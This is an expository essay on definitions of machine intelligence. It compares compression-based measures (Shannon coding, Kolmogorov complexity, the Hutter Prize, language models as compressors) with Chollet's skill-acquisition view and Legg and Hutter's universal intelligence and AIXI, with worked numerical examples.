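# Intelligence as compression and intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

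## Prediction, code length and the two senses of intelligence

AI researchers have proposed several formal definitions of intelligence that draw on two ideas. One links intelligence to prediction and compression, because a system that finds the regularities in data can predict what comes next and store the data in fewer bits. The other links it to learning. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Both ideas use the mathematical theory of how long a description of data needs to be, but they can rank the same systems differently. The difference matters most for large language models, which acquire most of their abilities by predicting text.

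One example is a 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. The human players were members of the public and, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also had no task-specific instructions. *VISTA* (2026) reports that there were 486 of them, that ten newcomers tried each game, and that the baseline for a level is the upper-median action count among those who finished it.

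If a model trained on much of the public internet learns an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person who has read a tiny fraction of it, whether the model is more intelligent depends on whether intelligence means the ability to do well or a rate of learning. Astra's score of 98.6% in that setup is evidence of skill. Its low action count is evidence about experience, since ARC Prize treats the number of actions as a measure of how much contact with a game a player needed. But the count starts at the first move, so it excludes the text Astra was trained on and the years the person spent handling objects, finding their way around rooms and perhaps playing video games. Measuring ability doesn't require knowing this history, but measuring a rate of learning requires knowing how much of it was relevant to the game.

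### What a system can do and how quickly it learns

Psychologists disagreed about this long before there were language models. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected dozens of definitions and found a basic split over whether intelligence is present performance or the capacity to learn. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". By that definition, a young child may be very intelligent, because children adapt fast. Judged on present performance, the same child does worse than an adult, who avoids mistakes the child will make. Legg and Hutter's view is closer to Woodrow's. They argue that solving a hard problem at once may only reflect experience, and that solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of answers. So they look instead for learning that is as quick as the problem allows.

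This distinction affects how to test intelligence. Most standard intelligence tests are what Legg and Hutter call static tests, which record answers to one-off problems. A quick learner with little schooling can score poorly on them. A dynamic test presents a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, so the score reflects how well the test-taker adapts during the test. Dynamic tests take more work to give to people because the tester has to act as a teacher, but a computer can do that job. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are much closer to dynamic tests than to written exams.

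The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when past learning offers little help. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallized intelligence, having had less time to accumulate it. Chollet maps skill onto crystallized intelligence and the ability to acquire skill onto fluid intelligence.

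*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the terms "crystallized" and "fluid" to a small neural network that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. The network went beyond memorising answers and learned a general algorithm from particular sums. The circuit that carried out the algorithm stopped changing once training ended. The paper counts this as crystallized understanding and treats fluid understanding, the discovery of a new principle while the system is in use, as a separate question.

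*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that Cattell's two factors come from correlations in people's test scores. They describe how individuals differ and do not identify two mechanisms in the head. Machine abilities may not cluster in the same way. This caveat applies to proposals such as *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which bases an "AGI score" from 0 to 100% on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, the modern descendant of Cattell's theory.

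Inferring ability from skill can also mislead. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and Chollet accepts that as good evidence of a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a chess program whose engineers supplied the knowledge, and it becomes doubtful for a system whose training covered the task very densely. Chollet therefore wants evaluators to account for prior knowledge and experience before comparing scores.

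### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The compression tradition starts from an equivalence between prediction and code length, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a message uses four symbols, A, B, C and D. A fixed-length code uses 2 bits for each, because two binary digits distinguish four cases. If A makes up half of all symbols, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each, a better code gives A, the most common symbol, the shortest codeword.

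| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average codeword length falls from 2 bits to 1.75, and the receiver can still read the message because no codeword is the beginning of another. A symbol predicted with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. The code length of a message is the sum of these lengths. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can have a shorter average length than the entropy of the source, which is the average of −log₂ p under the true probabilities.

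Most probabilities are not powers of one half, so their ideal code lengths are not whole numbers of bits. A symbol with probability 0.8 should take 0.32 bits, but a codeword must contain a whole number of bits. Entropy coders, the programs that turn probabilities into codes, can avoid this problem. Researchers usually pair language models with arithmetic coding, which represents the whole message as a single interval between 0 and 1. As *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes, the coder starts with the full interval, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that actually came, and repeats the process with that part.

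*Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) uses two symbols as its illustration, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If the message is AAB, the first A narrows the interval from 0–1 to 0–0.8, and the second narrows it to 0–0.64. B then selects the top fifth of what remains, 0.512–0.64. The width of that interval, 0.128, is the product of the three probabilities, and −log₂ 0.128 is 2.97 bits. The encoder sends enough binary digits to identify a range entirely inside the interval, which here takes 4 bits, 1001. Rounding up adds a large overhead for three symbols, but it adds at most about 2 bits to a message of any length. A thousand symbols from this source take about 722 bits on average, compared with 1,000 for a code that uses one bit per symbol.

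A predictor whose probabilities differ from the source's produces a longer code. If it gives A and B even odds, each symbol takes a full bit and the file doesn't shrink. If it reverses the true probabilities, assigning 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B, the average rises to 1.92 bits per symbol and the encoded file is nearly twice the size of the original. The average falls to the entropy only when the predictor uses the true probabilities.

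A language model can be used in this scheme unchanged, because at each point in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the resulting code length as the sum, over all tokens, of −log₂ p(token | the tokens before it). The receiver runs an identical copy of the model to get the same probabilities, decodes one token, adds it to the context and repeats.

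Pretraining also minimises that sum. The standard training objective, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log p over the training text. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, a model with a lower loss on a text can therefore store that text in fewer bits. If a weight update raises the probability of the right token from 1/8 to 1/2, the code becomes 2 bits shorter. Engineers usually report the loss in natural logarithms, so a loss of 2.0 per token is about 2.9 bits. Developers may add later training stages with other objectives, such as reward for solving problems, and minimising those objectives is no longer the same as minimising code length.

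The code length of a text leaves out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs to decode the text. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes if each weight occupies 16 bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) finds that models trained mainly on text compress other kinds of data better than standard compressors made for those kinds, and states that these compression rates disregard the size of the model. The code length alone is enough to measure how well a finished model predicts, but measuring how short a description the data has requires counting the model too.

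### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Kolmogorov complexity takes the second view to its limit. In place of one chosen predictor it allows every possible program, and it counts the program's own length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each worked out the idea in the 1960s. (Chollet writes it H.)

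Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a string of a trillion zeros. A very short program can print this string by looping a trillion times and printing a zero each time, because the number one trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write down. A trillion digits from tossing a fair coin almost certainly have no such program, and the shortest way to produce them is more or less to quote them in full. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

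K also reflects structure that a simple statistical predictor misses. A coder that tracks only how often each digit appears can't distinguish the first trillion digits of π from random digits, although a short program generates them all. However, no algorithm computes K for every string, because a candidate program may run for a very long time and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. The length of a compressed string plus the length of its decompressor gives an upper bound on K, but it doesn't rule out a shorter program.

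Relative complexity, K(a|b), is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as free input. Let b be a random string of a trillion bits and let a be the same string with every digit flipped. Without b, the shortest program for a is about a trillion bits long. With b, the program needs only the few bits that encode an instruction to flip each digit. If b were an unrelated random string, K(a|b) would be about as large as K(a). The difference K(a) − K(a|b) thus measures how much of the information needed to produce a is already in b. Chollet uses this measure to quantify the knowledge a system had before it was given a task.

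All these lengths depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first receives an interpreter, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that interpreter, whatever the string. A 10,000-bit interpreter is negligible next to a trillion-bit random string, but it is more than long enough to reverse the order of two strings whose complexities are 60 and 90 bits. One could even design a machine with a particular random string built in, which it prints on a one-bit command. Legg and Hutter reply that the constant is small for reasonable machines, though they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to single out the right one.

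Solomonoff turned description length into a rule for prediction. The universal prior gives a hypothesis with complexity K the weight 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of description halves the weight. If the program for a trillion zeros takes 100 bits, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while the weight of a particular trillion-bit random string is about 2 to the power of minus one trillion. Ordinary number puzzles show the same preference for short descriptions. After 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10. Legg and Hutter note that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the first four numbers, but the universal prior favours the one that gives 10 because it is much shorter to state.

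Solomonoff induction discards every program that contradicts the data so far and predicts the next symbol by averaging the predictions of the rest, weighted by the prior. Suppose that after four zeros only two programs remain: "always print 0", at 3 bits, and "print four zeros, then ones", at 7 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/128, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17. A 0 would take 0.09 bits to encode, while a 1 would take 4.1 bits and eliminate the first program.

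When a program of L bits generates the data, the total code length of the method's predictions never exceeds L bits, even if the sequence never ends, because the true program keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴸ throughout. The method can therefore make only a limited amount of error before it has in effect learned the rule. It is uncomputable, for the same reason that K is.

### Bits saved, reward earned, skill per unit of information

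Three kinds of measure use these ideas. Compression tests count the bits a system saves when it encodes data. Universal intelligence, proposed by Legg and Hutter, adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. Chollet's measure compares the skill a system reaches on new tasks with the information it used to get there. For Astra and the human players, these are three separate comparisons: how few bits each could use to encode the games' screens, how well each would do across every game a computer can run, and how much skill each gained relative to what it already knew and what it saw while playing.

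Universal intelligence measures the reward an agent earns, not how well it compresses data. The two are often confused, which is understandable because Kolmogorov complexity appears in the formula, and AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises the measure, makes its predictions with the universal prior. But the complexity in the formula is that of the environment, and it determines how much weight that environment receives. Legg and Hutter discuss text-compression tests separately, in their survey of existing tests and definitions, and record the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. They also describe an environment in which reward does not depend on prediction. Its observations follow a rich and complicated pattern, but the reward is always at its maximum, so an agent can earn a perfect score by doing nothing, without predicting any of the observations.

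## The case for measuring intelligence by compression

The argument that compression measures intelligence has four steps. First, a better predictor gives a shorter code. Second, predicting human writing very well requires a model of what produced it, including the language, the subject matter and the writer's reasoning. Third, having such a model amounts to understanding. Fourth, an intelligent system needs understanding to act well. Mathematicians have proved the first step, so the dispute is about the other three.

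### Mahoney's alternative to the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed instead using the compression ratio on a standard text, which can be measured without a judge. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as predicting how the sentence "Roses are" will continue.

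Mahoney also argued that optimal compression is the harder of the two problems. Suppose people complete "Roses are" with "red" half the time, and with "flowers" and "thorny" a quarter of the time each. A judge who knows these frequencies finds the human answers surprising by 1.5 bits on average. A machine that always says "red" surprises the judge by only 1 bit, so the judge would rate it as more human than a person. A compressor that favored "red" this heavily would do worse than one with the right frequencies. If it gave "red" a probability of 98% and the other two words 1% each, it would use an average of 3.3 bits per human answer instead of 1.5.

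Ten years later, Mahoney explained in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009) how a perfect text model could pass the Turing test. If a machine can compute the probability of any string, it can divide the probability of a question and answer together by the probability of the question alone. The result is the probability that a person would give that answer to the question, and the machine can choose its replies accordingly.

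No real model is perfect, so it matters how quickly the argument weakens as errors grow. Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* estimates that halving a model's avoidable loss, the part above the entropy of the text, doubles how long it can pass as human in a Turing test, because a judge collects evidence a little at a time. If each word provides 0.1 bits of evidence and the judge wants odds of about 1,000 to 1, which takes 10 bits, the judge needs 100 words to identify the machine. At 0.05 bits per word, the judge needs 200. On this account, a model becomes gradually harder to detect as it compresses better, and there is no threshold at which it begins to understand.

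In a 1999 paper, Mahoney tested seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*, with both books reduced to 26 letters and a space. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for the first book and 1.94 for the second. Experiments with human guessers had put the entropy of such text at no more than 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney then altered *Far from the Madding Crowd* by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases. The swaps worsened the better compressors' results more, which suggests that those programs had been using more of the spelling, grammar and meaning of English.

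### What the bits pay for

The Hutter Prize is a cash prize for compressing Wikipedia. Its question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates the link between prediction and knowledge with an encyclopedia passage missing twelve words. Someone who knows no English can fill a few gaps by copying nearby words. An English reader can see that one gap must be "two", because the passage then lists two types of reference. Only a reader who knows markup languages is likely to supply "attribute values".

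The same passage shows how few bits each piece of understanding saves. Suppose a pattern-matcher gives "two" a probability of 1/8 and a reader who can count gives it 0.9. Counting then saves 2.8 bits, while the full passage of about 470 characters would take around 380 bits at the average rate of the best prize entry.

Rudiak-Gould (2006) made this objection in an online discussion in the month the prize began. A losslessly compressed record of physics experiments might contain a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of randomness, so intelligence would make almost no difference to its size. Text also contains some information that intelligence can't compress. If an article gives the birth date of an obscure person, and the date could be any day in a century, even the best compressor needs about 15 bits to record it.

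The Hutter Prize organisers answer that every contestant has to encode the same noise. Unpredictable detail therefore adds equally to every total and doesn't change the ranking, but it can make the score greatly understate an improvement. If nine-tenths of a compressed file were incidental, a program that halved the rest would shrink the file by only 5%. Mahoney thinks the incidental share is much lower in text. If there are 1,000 ways to phrase an idea, encoding the choice takes about 10 bits, or roughly an eighth of the compressed size of a hundred-character sentence at current rates. But the figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, and it covers wording, not incidental facts such as birth dates.

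There is some evidence that compression tracks other abilities. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, as cited by He (2026) in *tufazip*, reports that language models that compress outside text better also have higher average benchmark scores. This correlation is only among language models, and a developer with more computing power and better data will usually produce a model that is better at both. The finding therefore supports compression as an indicator for language models more than as a definition of intelligence.

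### People predict well and compress badly

People are the usual standard of intelligence, yet they can't losslessly compress a book. Mahoney answers this objection by separating prediction from coding. Anyone who speaks English can predict that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", and prediction is the difficult part for a machine. A computer can easily turn probabilities into a code, but a person can't, because the decoder has to reproduce exactly the same probabilities and nobody's judgements are that stable.

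Researchers can still place people on the same scale by measuring how well they predict text, without asking them to produce a file. Claude Shannon had volunteers guess a text one character at a time, and from their guesses he estimated its entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Thomas Cover and Roger King later had people bet on the next character, and the upper limit of 1.3 in Mahoney's first paper comes from that experiment.

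Another objection to lossless compression as a test is that people remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording. That is lossy compression, which seems closer to understanding than lossless compression does. The JPEG format is also lossy, because it discards colour detail that the eye barely notices. In Mahoney's example, recorded speech of reasonable quality takes about 8,000 bits per second, while a compressed transcript of the words should take about 20. Mahoney still rejected lossy tests because people would have to judge the quality of the restored text. Rudiak-Gould preferred a judged contest for text and thought it would come to resemble the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition.

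The Hutter Prize organisers point out that anyone can make a lossy compressor lossless by adding a table of corrections. However, the corrections may take up far more space than the lossy output. A program that kept every fact in an article and lost the phrasing would have done something impressive, but most of its score would depend on how few bits it needed to restore the phrasing.

### Why a short description might indicate understanding

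A machine could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, often called Blockhead, to show that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. To exclude it, Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed that the machine must also have a compressed representation of the subject it is talking about. A table covering every 100-character exchange in a 27-symbol alphabet would need about 10¹⁴³ entries. A program that has learned grammar, arithmetic and a stock of facts can be far smaller, because it works out replies from general rules.

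Dowe and Hájek drew on the minimum message length principle, which judges a theory by the length of a message that first states the theory and then encodes the data using it. Their proposal adds compression to the Turing test, whereas Mahoney's replaces the test's conversation with compression. Dowe and Hájek's proposal also requires examiners to look inside the machine, since two machines that give identical replies can store what they know differently.

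*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay that LessWrong rejected because its author had used AI to polish it, offers a reasonable reply. It imagines compressing Blockhead's table into a short program that gives the same answers. The machine would still be carrying out a fixed policy that somebody had put there, so a short program may owe its rules to its programmer. The reply is weaker against a system that found the rules itself by learning from data. The process of compressing is therefore evidence of intelligence, while the size of the finished program is weak evidence of who or what did the compressing.

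Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave another reason to connect compression with understanding in *An Observation on Generalization*, a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. He wanted to explain why training a model on unlabelled data helps it with tasks it wasn't trained to do. Let X be a large collection of unlabelled text and Y a small set of data for some task. Apart from a small constant, a good compressor should need no more space for X and Y together than for the two compressed separately. If it needs less, it is using structure that they share.

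Suppose X takes 1,000,000 bits, Y takes 10,000, and the two together take 1,004,000. After encoding X, the compressor needs only 4,000 more bits for Y, so X supplied the other 6,000. An ideal compressor would reduce the 4,000 to the relative complexity K(Y|X). A learner that achieved this would have extracted everything in X that was useful for Y, so no other method could have extracted more. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network approximates this ideal in practice, because the network can represent many different programs and training searches among them.

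The supporting evidence came from iGPT, an OpenAI model trained without labels to predict images pixel by pixel. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier that used its internal representations recognised objects more accurately. Sutskever's argument explains why one dataset should help with another when they share structure, but not how much structure they share in any given case. He has since stressed that such models generalise much worse than people do.

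### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter started the Hutter Prize in August 2006, with Mahoney and Jim Bowery as fellow organisers. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the motive: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." Contestants first compressed a file of 100 million bytes. In 2020 Hutter made both the file and the prize fund ten times larger.

According to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*, the current file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as of 3 March 2006. About three-quarters of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and markup. The organisers chose a gigabyte because a person takes in roughly that much language over a lifetime.

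A Hutter Prize entry consists of a compressor and the archive it produces, which must recreate enwik9 exactly with no outside input, and the score is their combined size. If the compressor's size didn't count, a contestant could submit an empty archive and a one-gigabyte decompressor that printed the file. Counting the program makes memorisation pointless, because text moved from the archive into the program still adds to the total. It also makes the score an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of enwik9. For the 2024 winner, *fx2-cmix*, the compressor was 441,463 bytes and the archive 110,351,665, so the program was only 0.4% of the total.

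Each program may use 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, but no graphics processor. The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the machine's score on a standard speed test, or about 49 hours on one of the official test computers. The organisers considered adding a penalty for running time to the file size. Levin complexity does this by adding one bit for each doubling of the running time, but the penalty for a program that ran for a month would be only 21 bits more than for one that finished in a second. A fixed limit was more practical, and it kept the contest open to people with ordinary computers.

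An entry wins €500,000 multiplied by the fraction by which it shrinks the previous record, and it must shrink that record by at least 1%. As of October 2026, the record is 100,424,672 bytes, which Vladimir Ivanov's fx2-cmix-T reached on 24 July 2026. It was 7.5% smaller than a record set five days earlier and earned €37,300. Contestants have cut the total by about 14% from the 2019 baseline of 116,673,681 bytes, and Ivanov's entry accounts for half of that reduction.

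The record is 0.80 bits per character, well within Shannon's range for human readers. Mahoney estimated the human rate at about 1 bit for plain text, plus about a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation, and believed that the problem of building a language model would be solved once a program compressed this file as well as a person could predict it. By that estimate the prize entries passed the human level years ago, yet they are specialised compressors and can't hold a conversation. The comparison is loose, since the markup in enwik9 is easier to predict than prose and Shannon's volunteers saw only letters and spaces. But it shows that a compression rate near the human one is poor evidence of humanlike understanding when a program has been built for a single file.

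The rules explicitly allow such tuning, even if the entry fails on every other input. This encourages work like that on *cmix-obias*, which held the record for those five days. Its code descends from several earlier winners. Fifteen optimisations made it 76% faster, and its developer used the time saved to run a larger neural component. The gain was about 1%. The 2024 winner had improved on its predecessor partly by changing the order of the Wikipedia articles. Much of the skill in this work belongs to the programmer. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether recent entries learn syntax, meaning or just formatting, and suspects that they are overfitted to enwik9.

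Hutter answers that large gains will have to come from programs that learn rules from the data, because writing thousands of rules by hand is too laborious, and that such programs will also compress other text. Testing the winning programs on an unseen file of the same kind would show how far this is true of them, but the official score doesn't include such a test.

### Large models and the cost of their weights

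The prize rules exclude today's large language models by a wide margin. A model with 600 megabytes of weights is small by current standards, but the weights alone are six times the size of the record, without counting the compressed text. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if adding a terabyte of weights saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, the addition reduces the total size only when there are more than 800 terabytes of text to compress. The ban on graphics processors and the time limit would rule out most such models even if their weights did not count toward the total size.

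Grégoire Delétang and colleagues measured both sides of this in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces, then compressed the pieces with an arithmetic coder that used predictions from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Because Chinchilla accepts only text, they converted the image and sound bytes into text characters and separately stored the bits that didn't fit. The percentages below are the compressed size as a share of the original, excluding the model's weights.

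| Data | Chinchilla | Standard compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 8.3% | 32.3% (gzip) |
| Image patches | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

When Delétang and colleagues included Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights in the compressed size, each one-gigabyte dataset came out at about 140 times the size of the original, and ordinary compressors did far better. A much smaller network, with 3.2 million weights and trained only on Wikipedia text, compressed the Wikipedia dataset to about 18% of its original size with the weights included, but it more than doubled the size of the image and speech datasets.

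The results on images and speech suggest that training on text gave Chinchilla a general ability to pick up patterns in its input as it reads. They are weaker evidence of understanding. A system can predict a pixel from the pixels beside it without knowing what the picture shows, and the programs Chinchilla was compared with, PNG and FLAC, are fast and simple. The Wikipedia figure has another problem, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize organisers cite this kind of overlap as their reason for not scoring entries on a separate test set.

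In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) avoids the overlap by testing models on text published about a year after their release. On 2026 news articles, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3, an openly available model, needed 0.60 bits per byte, or 7.5% of the original size, while the general-purpose compressor zstd needed 2.47 bits per byte. Qwen3 compressed a papal encyclical from May 2026 to 0.56 bits per byte. Memorised passages therefore can't explain most of the success of such models. The same model needed 1.87 bits per byte on *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language.

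Counting the weights reverses the result here too. The smallest Qwen3 model Greene tested has 600 million weights and compressed the news sample to 0.80 bits per byte, but including the weights raises the total to about 4,800 bits per byte because the sample is only a megabyte long. The weights take up the same space however much text is compressed, so they add fewer bits per byte as the amount of text grows. Greene calculates that this model, with its weights included, would start to compress better than zstd at about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text.

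The argument for treating compression as understanding requires counting the model's weights as part of the compressed size, since a model with unlimited uncounted storage could be a lookup table. But the effect of counting them depends heavily on the size of the file. A model meant for all of human writing looks extremely inefficient when all its weights are counted against one gigabyte of text.

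Most of a neural network's size can be left out of the compressed total. The sender and receiver can start with the same small program and train identical networks as the file is transmitted, so the learned weights never have to be sent. The resulting total is called a prequential code length. In September 2026, he used this method to compress enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes with a network of 163 million weights, starting from pretrained weights that took up 4.33 megabytes. The result ranked second on Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark, which uses the same file as the prize but has looser hardware limits. It is about 5% larger than the prize record.

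*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes dropping the penalty for model size and scoring models on Wikipedia edits made after they were submitted, which they could not have memorised. Entrants would also receive the reigning champion's predictions, so that they earned credit only for information the champion had missed. These changes would let large models compete and would reward knowledge of how the world is changing, but they would also remove the link to Kolmogorov complexity, and with it the pressure to find a short description.

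### Prediction without a goal

An agent needs a way to choose actions, which even a perfect predictor of text lacks. Someone who could predict every move a weak chess player makes would still have to decide which moves to play in order to win. The Hutter Prize organisers accept this. They informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and name compression and the maximisation of utility as two key ingredients of a formal definition. They claim that good prediction is necessary for acting well. It doesn't follow that a better compressor always acts better, because two agents with the same model of the world can differ in how well they plan.

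A compression test also starts after somebody has chosen the data. *Compression Presupposes Its Object* makes this its main objection, arguing that coding theorems take a string as given and have no bearing on which string is worth describing. A doctor investigating an unknown illness has to decide what to measure before there are any results to compress, and a poor choice can leave nothing worth finding in the data. The Hutter Prize organisers made this choice by picking Wikipedia as a sample of human knowledge, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to make it for itself. In AIXI, the planner does this by choosing actions for their expected reward, including reward it can obtain only by first finding something out.

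## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence scores the results of an agent's actions, whereas a compression test scores only predictions. They surveyed psychologists' definitions and took three common elements from them: an individual in surroundings it doesn't fully know, a goal, and the flexibility to cope with many kinds of problem. They combined these into an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still uses the formula to ground its descriptions of human-level and superhuman AI.

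### Agent, environment and reward

The formula uses the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

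Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and switch to 0 or 2. The agent isn't told the rules and has to learn what to do from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats, so the same set-up can test agents that don't understand language.

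Scoring an agent in an environment requires combining its rewards over time into a single number. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by about 936 to 900. Reinforcement learning researchers usually handle this by discounting, which reduces later rewards more than earlier ones. The discount rate then determines which agent scores higher, and Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on an adjustable setting. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the relative weight of early and late rewards is part of each environment's definition. The value of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is its expected total reward there.

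### Weighting the environments

The "wide range of environments" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, given the limit on total reward. It includes games of chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its values:

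Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

In a toy version of the sum with three environments, a generalist earns 0.9 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third. A specialist earns the maximum in the third and nothing in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0 |
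| C | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.9/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.253. The specialist scores 1/1024, or about 0.001, so the generalist's score is 259 times as high. Mastering C would add less to the generalist's total than improving from 0.9 to 0.91 in A. The full sum is also weighted toward simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

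Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle called Occam's razor. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter maintain that yes was still the intelligent answer. Their weights reflect this, because a game with a special rule for round 13 takes a longer program to describe than the same game without it. If the rule adds 10 bits, the deadly game has about a thousandth of the weight of the harmless one. An agent that follows the obvious pattern will therefore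 do better on average.

### From a random agent to AIXI

Although nobody can calculate Υ exactly, Legg and Hutter can show how some agents compare. They rank a random agent below all others except those that try to do badly, because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it does well only at chess, an environment with a small weight.

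A very basic learning program ranks above both. It records which actions have brought the most reward after each observation, takes the best of these 90% of the time, and otherwise picks an action at random. This method gains something in almost every environment that has any structure. Remembering two steps instead of one improves the program further, and so does planning two steps ahead. For example, in one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb up for none. If it climbs, sliding down on the next turn gives 16 times the reward that resting would have given on that turn. A program that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom unless it happens to climb at random.

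AIXI ranks highest. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is and weights these hypotheses by Solomonoff induction. It then finds the course of action with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses and takes the first step.

If A, B and C were the only possible environments, AIXI would initially assign a probability of 89% to A, 11% to B and 0.3% to C. An observation that was impossible in A but equally likely in B and C would raise the probability of B to 97%. AIXI would then act mainly to do well in B. It might also spend a turn checking whether it was in C, if the information was likely to gain more reward than using the turn this way would lose.

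The formula guarantees AIXI the highest score. Υ is in effect an agent's expected reward in an environment picked at random using the universal prior, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that expected reward. Another agent may still beat AIXI in a particular environment, as the specialist probably would in C. Legg and Hutter don't say where people would rank, but they suspect that the human brain is so specialised for human senses that its universal intelligence might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms.

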